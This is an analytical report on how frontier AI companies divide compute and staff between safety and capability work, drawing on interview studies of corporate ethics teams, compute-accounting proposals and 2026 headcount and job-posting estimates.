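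Some of this evidence could be public. A company could use the audited compute accounts that Lifland recommends to prove that safety research kept its chips after a team disappeared. Public goals with deadlines also help. Anthropic published its jailbreak goal with a deadline of January 2027 and a benchmark for success, so outsiders could see whether it reported a result on time, whichever team did the work. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, which weakens this evidence.

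### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known dual-use method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make ChatGPT popular. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

Safety researchers helped to develop RLHF because it is very hard to express in code what people want, and a system that pursues a badly specified goal may do harm. People can often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. The method also solved a commercial problem. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. RLHF makes the model follow instructions, and the method became central to commercial chatbots.

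Safety researchers disagree about whether their work on RLHF did more good than harm. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online essay by a researcher who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, defends the work. One commenter objects that ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The commenter guesses that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, and gives RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Another commenter doubts that the safety researchers made so much difference, arguing that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good by itself.

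The $10 billion is a guess, and ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than GPT-3 and a free website that anyone could use. If a product team would have built RLHF anyway, as the reply holds, safety researchers did little to speed up the race. But then a company with no interest in safety would have paid for RLHF too, so even if that money is counted as safety spending, it is weak evidence of how much the company cares about safety.

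Counting by team can also make the safety share look too high. At OpenAI, Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of increasingly large language models. The last had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was among the largest in the industry at the time. A count based on the researchers' field would have put that work under safety, although training bigger models is a clear case of capability research.

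Safety and capability training still overlap. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in current models, a single stage of reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A company could split the compute for this stage in proportion to the number of training problems of each kind, but the result would be rough, because practice at following instructions carefully may help a model both to refuse a dangerous request and to finish a long programming task.

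### Where to draw the line

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is the most careful attempt to settle such cases. It seeks a definition that a law or voluntary agreement could use to limit compute for capability work, and it sets three tests for that definition.

- A tight limit on the compute that counts as capability work should slow AI progress substantially.
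- This should remain true when companies change or relabel their activities to get around the limit.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it really helps capabilities.

The simplest definition that passes all three counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield start from that definition but exempt some categories, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They do so because companies can use the exempt compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would consider dropping one or both and counting that work as capability too.

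Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt capability work by mistake. If an auditor wrongly classes a safety project as capability work, the company has to fit it under the limit and may drop it, but wrongly exempting a type of capability work lets the company move much more compute into it, and the limit stops working. They also think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use hardly any compute. That is sensible for a limit on compute, but it means that the low-compute safety research described earlier will barely show up in the figures.

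Dean and Larsen's definition, published the same day, looks stricter because it counts work with any positive effect on capabilities as capability research. Read literally, it would cover nearly all research, since even a better test for deception may help a company build a more reliable product. In practice, Dean and Larsen allow for "minimal" effects. They admit to having no crisp definition and say the exact line is not that important as long as a company cannot use exempt research compute to advance its capabilities a lot.

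The choice of rule matters a lot when someone quotes the result as a safety share. Suppose a company uses 84 of its 100 units of R&D compute for pure capability research, 10 for dual-use work such as RLHF, and 6 for narrow safety work.

| Rule for the 10 dual-use units | Safety share | Capability share |
|---|---|---|
| All capability | 6% | 94% |
| Half and half | 11% | 89% |
| All safety | 16% | 84% |

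A critic can say that the company in this example spends nearly 16 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and the company can reply that it spends about 5 times as much. Each figure is correct under its own rule. The dual-use argument narrows the gap, but even under the more generous rule, safety gets less than half of the third that Bengio and Hinton's group asked for.

The strict and generous rules can also show opposite trends. If narrow safety work falls from 6 units to 4 the next year while dual-use work grows from 10 to 30, the safety share falls to 4% under the strict rule and rises to 34% under the generous one. A company that reported only the generous figure could claim to have doubled its commitment to safety even though it had cut its narrow safety research by a third.

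Another method counts only the dual-use work that a company does because of safety. If the company would have done 8 of the 10 units of dual-use work for commercial reasons anyway, the other 2 bring the safety share to 8%. This method is closest to what most people mean by investing in safety, but it requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done, and the company has a strong incentive to overstate its safety share. It would be more practical for companies to publish separate figures for narrow safety, dual-use and capability work. Companies that release a breakdown of their compute, as Anthropic did in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, could do this and let readers decide how much dual-use work to count as safety.

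A strict definition of safety work, like Westover and Sheffield's, is a good basis for a limit on capability research because it errs on the side of slowing AI down. But it is likely to understate how much safety work a company does, so it shouldn't be used to accuse one of neglect. How work is classified also affects how safe it is to fix a percentage in advance. Gan finds that committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

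### The race to the top

Amodei's hope for a "race to the top" implies that a company's own ratio can be the wrong measure. If Anthropic shows that a company can sell a leading model with strong safeguards, customers and legislators may start to expect the same of its rivals. Suppose a company devotes 10 of its 100 units of research compute to safety, and its example leads three rivals of the same size to raise their safety compute from 2 units to 5 each. The rivals add 9 units in total, almost as much as the company's own 10, but the company's safety share is still 10%.

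Amodei restated the idea in October 2026 in a public reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. He writes that a company's example influences its rivals far more strongly when its models are among the most capable, and that much of what Calvin criticises follows from this strategy.

Calvin listed nine things that seemed to him at odds with Anthropic's stated concern about AI. They included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected to a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

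Amodei replied that the compute deals and research spending were ordinary business, that the policy needed to be more flexible, and that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the comment better. He then listed steps that had cost the company money. Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

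Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them. He describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but inadequate, and thinks Anthropic could be the best of the available companies without being good enough.

Amodei's list supports the narrower claim that ratios leave things out. Lobbying for a law uses almost no compute, and refusing a sale doesn't show up in a count of safety staff. But ratios also leave out much of Calvin's list. For example, a company's safety share can stay at 6% of compute while its total compute, and with it its capability research, grows tenfold.

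It is unclear whether Anthropic's example has influenced its rivals. Other frontier developers have adopted similar safety frameworks, but Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that this does not prove Anthropic was the cause, because regulators could have pushed all of them in the same direction. The best evidence of influence would be an expensive safeguard that rivals copied soon after Anthropic introduced it and before any law required it. Frameworks written since California and the European Union began to regulate frontier models are much weaker evidence. If rivals follow Anthropic, they may also follow it when it loosens a commitment, as Calvin says it did with the Responsible Scaling Policy.

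Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about unregulated AI, thinks incentives have outweighed good intentions at every company. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he argues that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He calls Anthropic the most striking case because it talked about safety the most. Amodei has conceded part of this. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his admission that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

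There is a little evidence that customers will reward a company for restraint, which is one of the conditions under which racing stops being profitable. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But customers were responding to a very public dispute, and a few days of downloads are weak evidence of a lasting preference for the safer product. Customers can hardly reward a company for spending more on safety research if they cannot tell whether it does.

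Companies also cannot see what their competitors spend, so they have little reason to match it. Dean and Larsen think audited compute accounts could change this. They argue that if competitors and the public could trust a company that said it was holding back, a race to the top might become possible as evidence of danger grew. A defender of the race to the top therefore has good reason to want more detailed ratios, even while arguing that the current ones mislead.

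## The view that ethics functions are weak because of how companies are organised

Researchers who have interviewed ethics staff at technology companies think these staff have almost no say in which products launch. The researchers report shortages of people and money, but trace them to how the companies reward work and make decisions. If they are right, a bigger budget or team would achieve little unless ethics staff also had more authority.

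The best-known interviews took place before 2023, mostly at large technology companies rather than frontier developers. They are still the most detailed accounts of what happens when an ethics owner asks a product team to change something.

### Three beliefs that absorb ethics

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were formally responsible for ethics at well-known technology companies or had made it a personal mission. All of them worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California, and most had a background in computer science. The researchers also attended meetings of ethics owners and drew on their earlier fieldwork.

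Nearly all the interviewees said their jobs existed because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica. An ethics owner therefore has to bring criticism of the business into the company while working by its rules. Metcalf and colleagues argue that three beliefs common in the industry limit what this work can achieve.

One is meritocracy, the belief that people rise through ability, so people who succeed at engineering can be trusted to judge other matters too. Some companies relied on engineers to say whether a possible harm was realistic, so the engineers could dismiss it. Belief in meritocracy also leads companies to favour codes of conduct and training courses, which are meant to help individuals make good decisions. The company can then blame an individual when something goes wrong.

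Technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical solutions, leads companies to look for toolkits and checklists. These can help when a product is faulty, for instance because its training data left some groups out. But as Moss told a seminar reported by Stanford HAI, many of the most persistent social effects of technology come from products that work exactly as intended. For example, a face recognition system that makes no mistakes is more useful to a government that wants to track protesters than one that makes some. Completing a checklist may also give the impression that the company has no more ethics work to do.

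Under market fundamentalism, the belief that the market will pick out the best ideas, ethics work has to pay for itself or at least cost nothing. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. An executive said that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by following rules that "kind of don't even exist". This is the incentive argument for underfunding, seen from inside a company. Ethics work that prevents a lawsuit can survive under this belief more easily than work that benefits people who will never be customers.

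Metcalf and colleagues expect two bad results. The first is that companies get used to small lapses. They cite Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and still came to treat warning signs as normal. NASA at least knew clearly which outcomes it could not accept, such as the loss of a crew, while technology companies had no such limits. Frontier developers have since written limits for catastrophic risks, but not for ethics.

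The second problem is that companies copy one another's approach to ethics, including what it overlooks. They publicise their ethics initiatives and study each other's scandals, but rarely mention products they decided not to launch, so other companies can't learn from those successes. This secrecy also makes ethics teams hard to judge from outside, because a team that had stopped five harmful products would look no more active than one that had stopped none.

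### Six tensions in an ethics owner's job

*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) uses further interviews and observation in Silicon Valley to describe six tensions in the job. The examples below are invented.

- **Personal ethics and corporate duty.** An ethics owner who opposes all military work may have to review a military contract.
- **Harms and benefits.** It is easier to get a feature removed because it reveals people's addresses than to get one added because it would help blind users.
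- **Business models.** A company that sells to the public can change how its product behaves. One that sells to other businesses also has to worry about what those businesses do with it, so the same review process may not suit both.
- **Measurable and unmeasurable effects.** The company tracks clicks and sales, but has no figure for a scandal that did not happen.
- **Users and non-users.** The company has data about the person who bought a voice recorder and none about the visitors whose voices it picks up.
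- **Context and scale.** Whether a joke is harmful depends on who hears it, but the company wants one rule for every team and country.

Moss and Metcalf expect ethics owners to work within these tensions while protecting the company's profits, not to resolve them. They recommend publishing case studies, discussing failures and working with civil society groups, all of which rely on persuasion. Several of these tensions also exist in other jobs. A company's lawyers, for example, may dislike its clients and deal with cases that depend on context. But managers have a stronger reason to listen to lawyers than to ethics owners, because they may end up in court if they don't.

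### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers and product managers, and 21 were in the United States. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. Some had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews.

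Most often, the organisations acted only when outsiders forced them to. Some interviewees made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, management created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models already on their way to release.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how products get past ethics staff. They interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

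Launch dates were the main obstacle to ethics work. Leaders set them partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money needed to meet those dates. Ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model, when any serious change would cause a delay. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), ethics teams sometimes asked for a delay and the manager in charge refused. One former ethics worker said that no vice president wanted to defend a team that got in the way of someone's launch.

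Metrics made this worse. Companies judged product teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users. James (a pseudonym), an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for evidence that slowing the product down would save more money than it cost. He never saw strong enough evidence, so the company kept pursuing engagement. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also lacked measures that captured what their work achieved, and some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none.

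When companies reorganise often, ethics staff lose their contacts. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Reorganisations disrupt everyone, but they probably do more damage to people who depend on personal relationships than to people who can cite a rule.

As a result, individuals bore the risk of raising problems. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who found problems just before or after a launch, without protection if he raised them. Many interviewees said the pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups, and cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019) describes the same incentives, under which "moral victories can look like punishment" while questionable products earn large bonuses.

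Little of this came from open hostility, since most product teams were friendly and some were eager to help. Kate, who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This worked with only some teams, so whether a product got a proper review depended on who was building it.

A weakness of these studies is that they mostly rely on ethics staff describing their own lack of influence. Plenty of employees in other departments also think their work deserves more support, and none of the studies included a comparison group, such as security engineers. The samples are also self-selected. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or those with the worst experiences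 may have been too afraid to.

A little evidence also comes from people outside the ethics teams. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This evidence comes from very few people, but it cannot be explained by grievances among ethics staff.

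### One feature from proposal to launch

An invented example shows how these obstacles combine. A company plans an AI agent to answer shops' phone calls and decide who gets a refund. Its ethics owner fears that the agent will wrongly refuse callers with strong accents more often than others.

| Week | What happens | What the ethics owner lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A product manager proposes the agent and promises a launch in week 16 | Information: nobody has to tell the ethics owner |
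| 6 | Engineers choose recorded calls for training, with no note of the callers' accents | Information: nobody can check how the agent treats different accents |
| 10 | The ethics owner hears about the agent from a colleague and runs a small test | A measure: the company has never said how big a difference is too big |
| 12 | A reorganisation moves the engineer who had agreed to run a larger test | An ally |
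| 15 | The ethics owner asks for a month's delay, and the product manager refuses | A veto |
| 16 | The company launches the agent | |

With no budget for the test in week 10, the ethics owner listens to 200 calls from people who deserved a refund, half of whom have strong accents. The agent wrongly refused 13 of the 100 callers with strong accents and 9 of the other 100. In samples this small, chance would produce a gap of that size more than a third of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real gap of four percentage points, the ethics owner would need about 950 calls from each group. In the meeting, the product manager can say that a month's delay would cost $2 million, while the ethics owner can only say that the agent may wrongly refuse callers with strong accents more often.

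More money would pay for the larger test, but it would not bring the ethics owner into the project in week 1 or move the launch date. A veto without money would not work well either, because the ethics owner would be stopping a product on a hunch, and product teams would soon learn to keep their plans quiet. Early notice is probably the cheapest improvement, since the engineers could have collected information about accents in week 6 at little cost. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said early consultations had gone well.

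Some critics still want a veto. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, the power to stop a system, with nobody able to overrule them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly asks companies to state publicly who can stop a system, rather than only recommend a delay. It compares this to a rocket launch, where any one station can hold the countdown by calling "no-go".

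But people who check a rocket know what to look for, such as a pressure within a certain range. Fairness has few standards like that. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that when they recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. A veto would leave the choice of threshold to one person, and a company that disliked the results could appoint someone who never used the veto. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, warns more generally against treating a safety culture as a component that companies can install.

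### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Ali and colleagues explain their findings with a theory that the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan published in 1977. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while their daily work carries on separately. For example, a school principal can announce a new teaching policy but is not in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. They called this separation of policy from practice decoupling.

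A policy can fail because staff ignore it, or because they follow it but it does not achieve its purpose, as Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell explained in 2012. For example, a company might require a fairness test that no team runs, or every team might run the test and then launch regardless of the result. Bromley and Powell thought the second problem was becoming more common, because outsiders now demand transparency and an ignored policy looks like a moral failure. They expected it particularly where results are hard to measure, as they are in ethics.

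If decoupling explains the weakness of ethics teams, a scandal should produce new principles and new teams faster than it changes products. Practice should also vary a lot between teams, and companies should reform repeatedly without settling on a stable arrangement. The interviews fit the prediction about variation well. OpenAI has repeatedly created and dissolved safety teams, which looks like the predicted cycle of reform, though a company that often changes its research plans might do the same.

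The legal scholar Lauren Edelman described a related problem, symbolic compliance. When a law is vague, companies respond by setting up offices and procedures, which courts then accept as evidence that a company is obeying the law, even if its conduct has not changed. Edelman's example was the growth of human resources departments after the United States banned discrimination at work, and Ari Waldman later found the same pattern in privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), suggests that symbolic compliance may already be happening in responsible AI.

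The two theories differ on what regulation would do. Decoupling is more common where nobody checks, so inspections should narrow the gap. Symbolic compliance predicts that a company can pass an inspection without changing how it treats people, because the inspectors look at its paperwork. A few studies in the review fit Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance better. In finance, health care and human resources, where privacy or discrimination law already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave the job to people who knew how to do it.

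California's frontier AI law may provide another test. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they write the framework themselves. If companies comply symbolically, their frameworks should contain long descriptions of process and few firm conditions for stopping a launch. The number of launches that companies delayed or changed because of their frameworks would be a better measure of the law's effect than the number of frameworks published.

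### What gives audit and drug safety their force

Financial auditors, like ethics teams, bring unwelcome news shortly before a deadline, but they do not have to rely on goodwill because the company needs their sign-off. A company that sells shares to the American public must file annual accounts that an independent auditor has examined. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer have also had to certify the accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

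Drug companies share the decision to launch with an outside regulator. A manufacturer cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. It must also report serious side effects after the launch, and in the European Union it must name a qualified person responsible for monitoring them. If similar rules covered the refund agent, the company could not sell it without running the test on 950 calls from each group, and the product manager would have budgeted for the test from the start.

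Legal backing does not guarantee good work. Companies pay their own auditors, and Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Auditors and drug regulators also have detailed standards that took decades to develop. If a law gave ethics owners the same power now, they would still have to decide for themselves what counts as fair enough.

Privacy is a closer comparison, and many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed saw privacy and security checks as an example to follow. European law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. They have no veto, but they do have the kind of protection that Dave lacked.

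Scholars disagree about whether such laws should be precise. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose work Rakova and colleagues summarise, found that vague privacy rules gave privacy officers power because companies had to rely on the officers' judgement about what the rules meant. Edelman and Waldman found that vague rules let companies get away with empty procedures. Both findings could be true. A company that is unsure what a regulator will accept needs an expert, but if the regulator looks only at documents, the expert may simply advise the company on which ones to produce.

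Ethics review of research on people depends heavily on legal backing, even when the work is the same. American universities generally need approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people, because federal research money depends on it. Companies often have no such board. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts on AI safety and ethics describe the lack of a board as an obstacle to such research in industry. Two of them cited Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in 2014, in which the company altered users' news feeds to test whether it affected their mood.

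### What newer studies add

Ethics work has become more formal since most of these interviews. Deng and colleagues report that studies published since 2023 describe more dedicated jobs and more routine fairness testing. Some companies now check AI tools against risk thresholds before release, and some staff have performance targets that include documenting model tests. The researcher Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

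Despite the shift, companies still put responsible AI work behind other AI development. More than 120 of the 161 studies report this, including some from 2024 and 2025. Because that total covers the whole period since 2019, we can't tell from it whether the problem has shrunk. The evidence also comes largely from interviews, and only two of the studies are controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which gives them a good view of the industry but also an interest in how it is portrayed.

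An ethics team can make other staff less careful. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that they commonly assumed a dedicated ethics or compliance unit was handling ethical questions. The managers also had little incentive to slow down for such questions. This supports OpenAI's point that ethics should not belong to one team, although spreading the work across teams would not change those incentives.

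Most agent developers are much smaller than the companies in the early interviews. The reviewers found that start-ups have more trouble supporting responsible AI work than large companies do, because they are struggling to stay in business and have no dedicated team. At a firm that rents its model from another company, an ethics owner who found a problem in the model would also have to persuade that company to fix it.

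The largest gap in this research concerns frontier developers. Most of the studies in the review cover older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study. Launch pressure and reorganisations are easy to find at these developers, but it is less clear that their staff hold the same beliefs as staff at a social media company in 2019, particularly about safety.

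### Why safety teams have higher standing

Safety researchers at frontier developers generally have more influence than ethics staff, and the organisational explanation has to account for this. Their backgrounds are part of the reason. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic. They included Jared Kaplan, whose research on how models improve with size became the basis of Anthropic's strategy for building them. People who cared about safety were therefore in charge of Anthropic from the start, whereas ethics owners usually arrived at an established company after a scandal.

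Safety researchers also benefit from meritocracy. They train and test models, so engineers see them as colleagues with relevant skills, and rival companies want to hire them. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. An ethics owner with a philosophy degree has fewer potential employers, and the company worries less if they threaten to leave.

Catastrophic risk also fits what frontier developers believe about their own products. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussions about AI that improves itself, and they said these were encouraged. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in 2019 said responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" where they worked. The companies and the years differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a warning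 that a model may become dangerously powerful implies that the company is good at building powerful models, while a warning that it treats some customers unfairly implies that the company has done something badly.

Safety staff have also gained some formal protection. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised employees a way to report breaches anonymously. California's law protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, but it would not cover someone who reported the refund agent's treatment of accents.

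This suggests that AI companies can give a concern real weight when their leaders believe in it and the law supports it. Doing so may also be less disruptive for catastrophic risks, because a threshold for biological weapons affects only the most capable models, whereas a fairness standard could delay almost any product.

### Are specialists, pay or measurement to blame?

Ethics teams might be weak simply because too few people have the skills to do the work, and there is good evidence of such a shortage. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even people assigned to responsible AI often lacked the necessary training. Some tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer it from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant.

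Companies decide how many specialists to hire and train. If a shortage of specialists were the main constraint, vacancies would probably go unfilled and the few people with the right skills would have secure jobs. The review instead describes leaders who direct hiring towards products, and ethics roles with little job security. Rakova and colleagues' sample also included 11 volunteers, which suggests that, in 2019 at least, some companies had people willing to do ethics work but had not created jobs for them.

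Low pay for ethics work could lead people to choose capability research instead. None of these interview studies compares salaries, so there is little evidence to test this. The explanation is more plausible for engineers, who could do either kind of work, than for philosophers and social scientists, whose main alternative is often a university job. Practitioners in the review said that colleagues avoided responsible AI work, but they blamed a lack of time, staff and support.

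The most serious rival explanation is that ethics work is hard to measure, which would make it hard to manage in any organisation. Yet safety researchers and security engineers have more standing than ethics staff, even though safety researchers have no reliable measure of whether a model shares its developers' goals and security engineers cannot count the break-ins they prevented. Difficulty of measurement seems to do the most harm when a company uses metrics to allocate time and promotions, which is a choice about how to organise work.

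Dave's first advice was that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics or fairness one of the company's main metrics. A company could check this by recording its fairness test results alongside its launch decisions. If products with bad results still launched on schedule, a better metric would not be enough.

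## How many people work on safety and ethics

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of her column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. That is about 3.4%.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls her figures "a rough estimate". She concludes that investment in safety roles looks negligible next to spending on making systems more powerful. A headcount only partly supports this, because it does not measure spending and many of the other 96.6% of employees sell products, run offices or draft contracts rather than make models more capable.

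### What Olson's count includes

Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. The four-company average of 3.4% is therefore much higher than xAI's own percentage.

It may also make OpenAI look slightly worse. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous online article, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that month. If so, 4.4% worked on safety, compared with about 2.7% at the other three companies combined. This is surprising because those three include Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, and the gap may reflect how "safety" was defined more than real differences between the companies. Mentat points out that Olson's method is undisclosed and that "safety" could mean alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards,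 policy work, or trust and safety, which usually means dealing with abusive users. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs many people for trust and safety.

Critics sometimes use a much smaller number for OpenAI. Intelligibberish counts only the seven members of the mission alignment team, who made up less than 0.2% of the company's workforce. They moved to other jobs in the company when OpenAI disbanded the team. By Olson's estimate, OpenAI had nearly 30 times as many safety staff as the seven in that team.

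The number of employees is also uncertain because these companies grow so quickly. Intelligibberish puts Anthropic's headcount at about 1,500 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing, reports roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. At a steady rate of growth, the company would have passed 3,000 by mid-March. If Olson's total includes a figure close to 1,500 for Anthropic, correcting it would lower her result from 3.4% to about 3%.

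Growth this fast also puts any percentage out of date within months. A safety team that stayed at 100 people would have gone from almost 11% of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024 to less than 2% in September 2026. To keep its share, it would have had to grow to more than 560.

### Safety staff as a share of researchers

People who think companies neglect safety usually mean that they favor capability research over safety research, so it makes more sense to compare safety staff with research staff than with all employees. Olson's estimate doesn't include the number of research staff, so the table uses assumed shares of 20%, 30% and 40% of 11,000 employees. It also includes the case where only half of the 373 safety staff are researchers, since some may work on policy or enforcement.

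| Assumed research share of employees | Research staff | Safety share if all 373 are researchers | Safety share if half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,200 | 17% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 3,300 | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 4,400 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

Dividing by the number of researchers instead of all employees raises the safety share from 3.4% to between 8.5% and 17%. In the middle row, there are about eight other researchers for every safety researcher, compared with 28 other employees when all staff are counted. Some of those other researchers study economics or the effects of AI on society rather than capabilities.

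If half of the safety staff are not researchers, most of the increase disappears. The two uncertainties partly cancel out, which is a reason not to quote 17% as the fair version of Olson's figure. The 17% assumes a small research staff and a safety staff made up entirely of researchers.

The share of all employees who work on safety still shows how unusual that work is within a company, and it reflects the fact that salary money spent on a new salesperson could have gone to a safety researcher. But it is a poor way to compare companies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) note in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that Google's existing sales organisation distributes Google DeepMind's models. DeepMind's headcount therefore leaves out most of the people who sell its products, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's include them. DeepMind would appear to care more about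 safety than OpenAI even if the two had identical research staff.

### Whom the companies are hiring

The research group Epoch AI published Denain and Hutcheson's study of the jobs that the same four companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs had become the largest category of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
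| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising four sales jobs for every research job, and Anthropic between two and three. OpenAI's chip programme had 21 openings, which according to the study were 3% of the company's openings. That implies about 700 in all, including roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales.

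Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety jobs, so their data can't be used to tell whether safety hiring was rising or falling. Openings for alignment researchers probably fall under research, while a job investigating misuse could fall under several headings. All research jobs together made up only 7% of the openings at OpenAI, which suggests that safety researchers were a small part of recruitment.

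Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Denain and Hutcheson explain that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires, one or none. If companies tend to recruit several researchers through one general advertisement but list each sales job separately by city, the research share of hires would be higher than 12% or 7%.

Even so, hiring in this pattern would lower the safety share of all employees at a company that treated safety no worse than before. For example, a hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, including 400 researchers, 40 of whom work on safety. It then doubles in size, and 12% of the new employees are researchers, as in Anthropic's postings. If one in ten of the new researchers works on safety, the company gains 12 safety researchers. Safety researchers remain 10% of research staff but fall from 4% to 2.6% of all employees, a drop of about a third.

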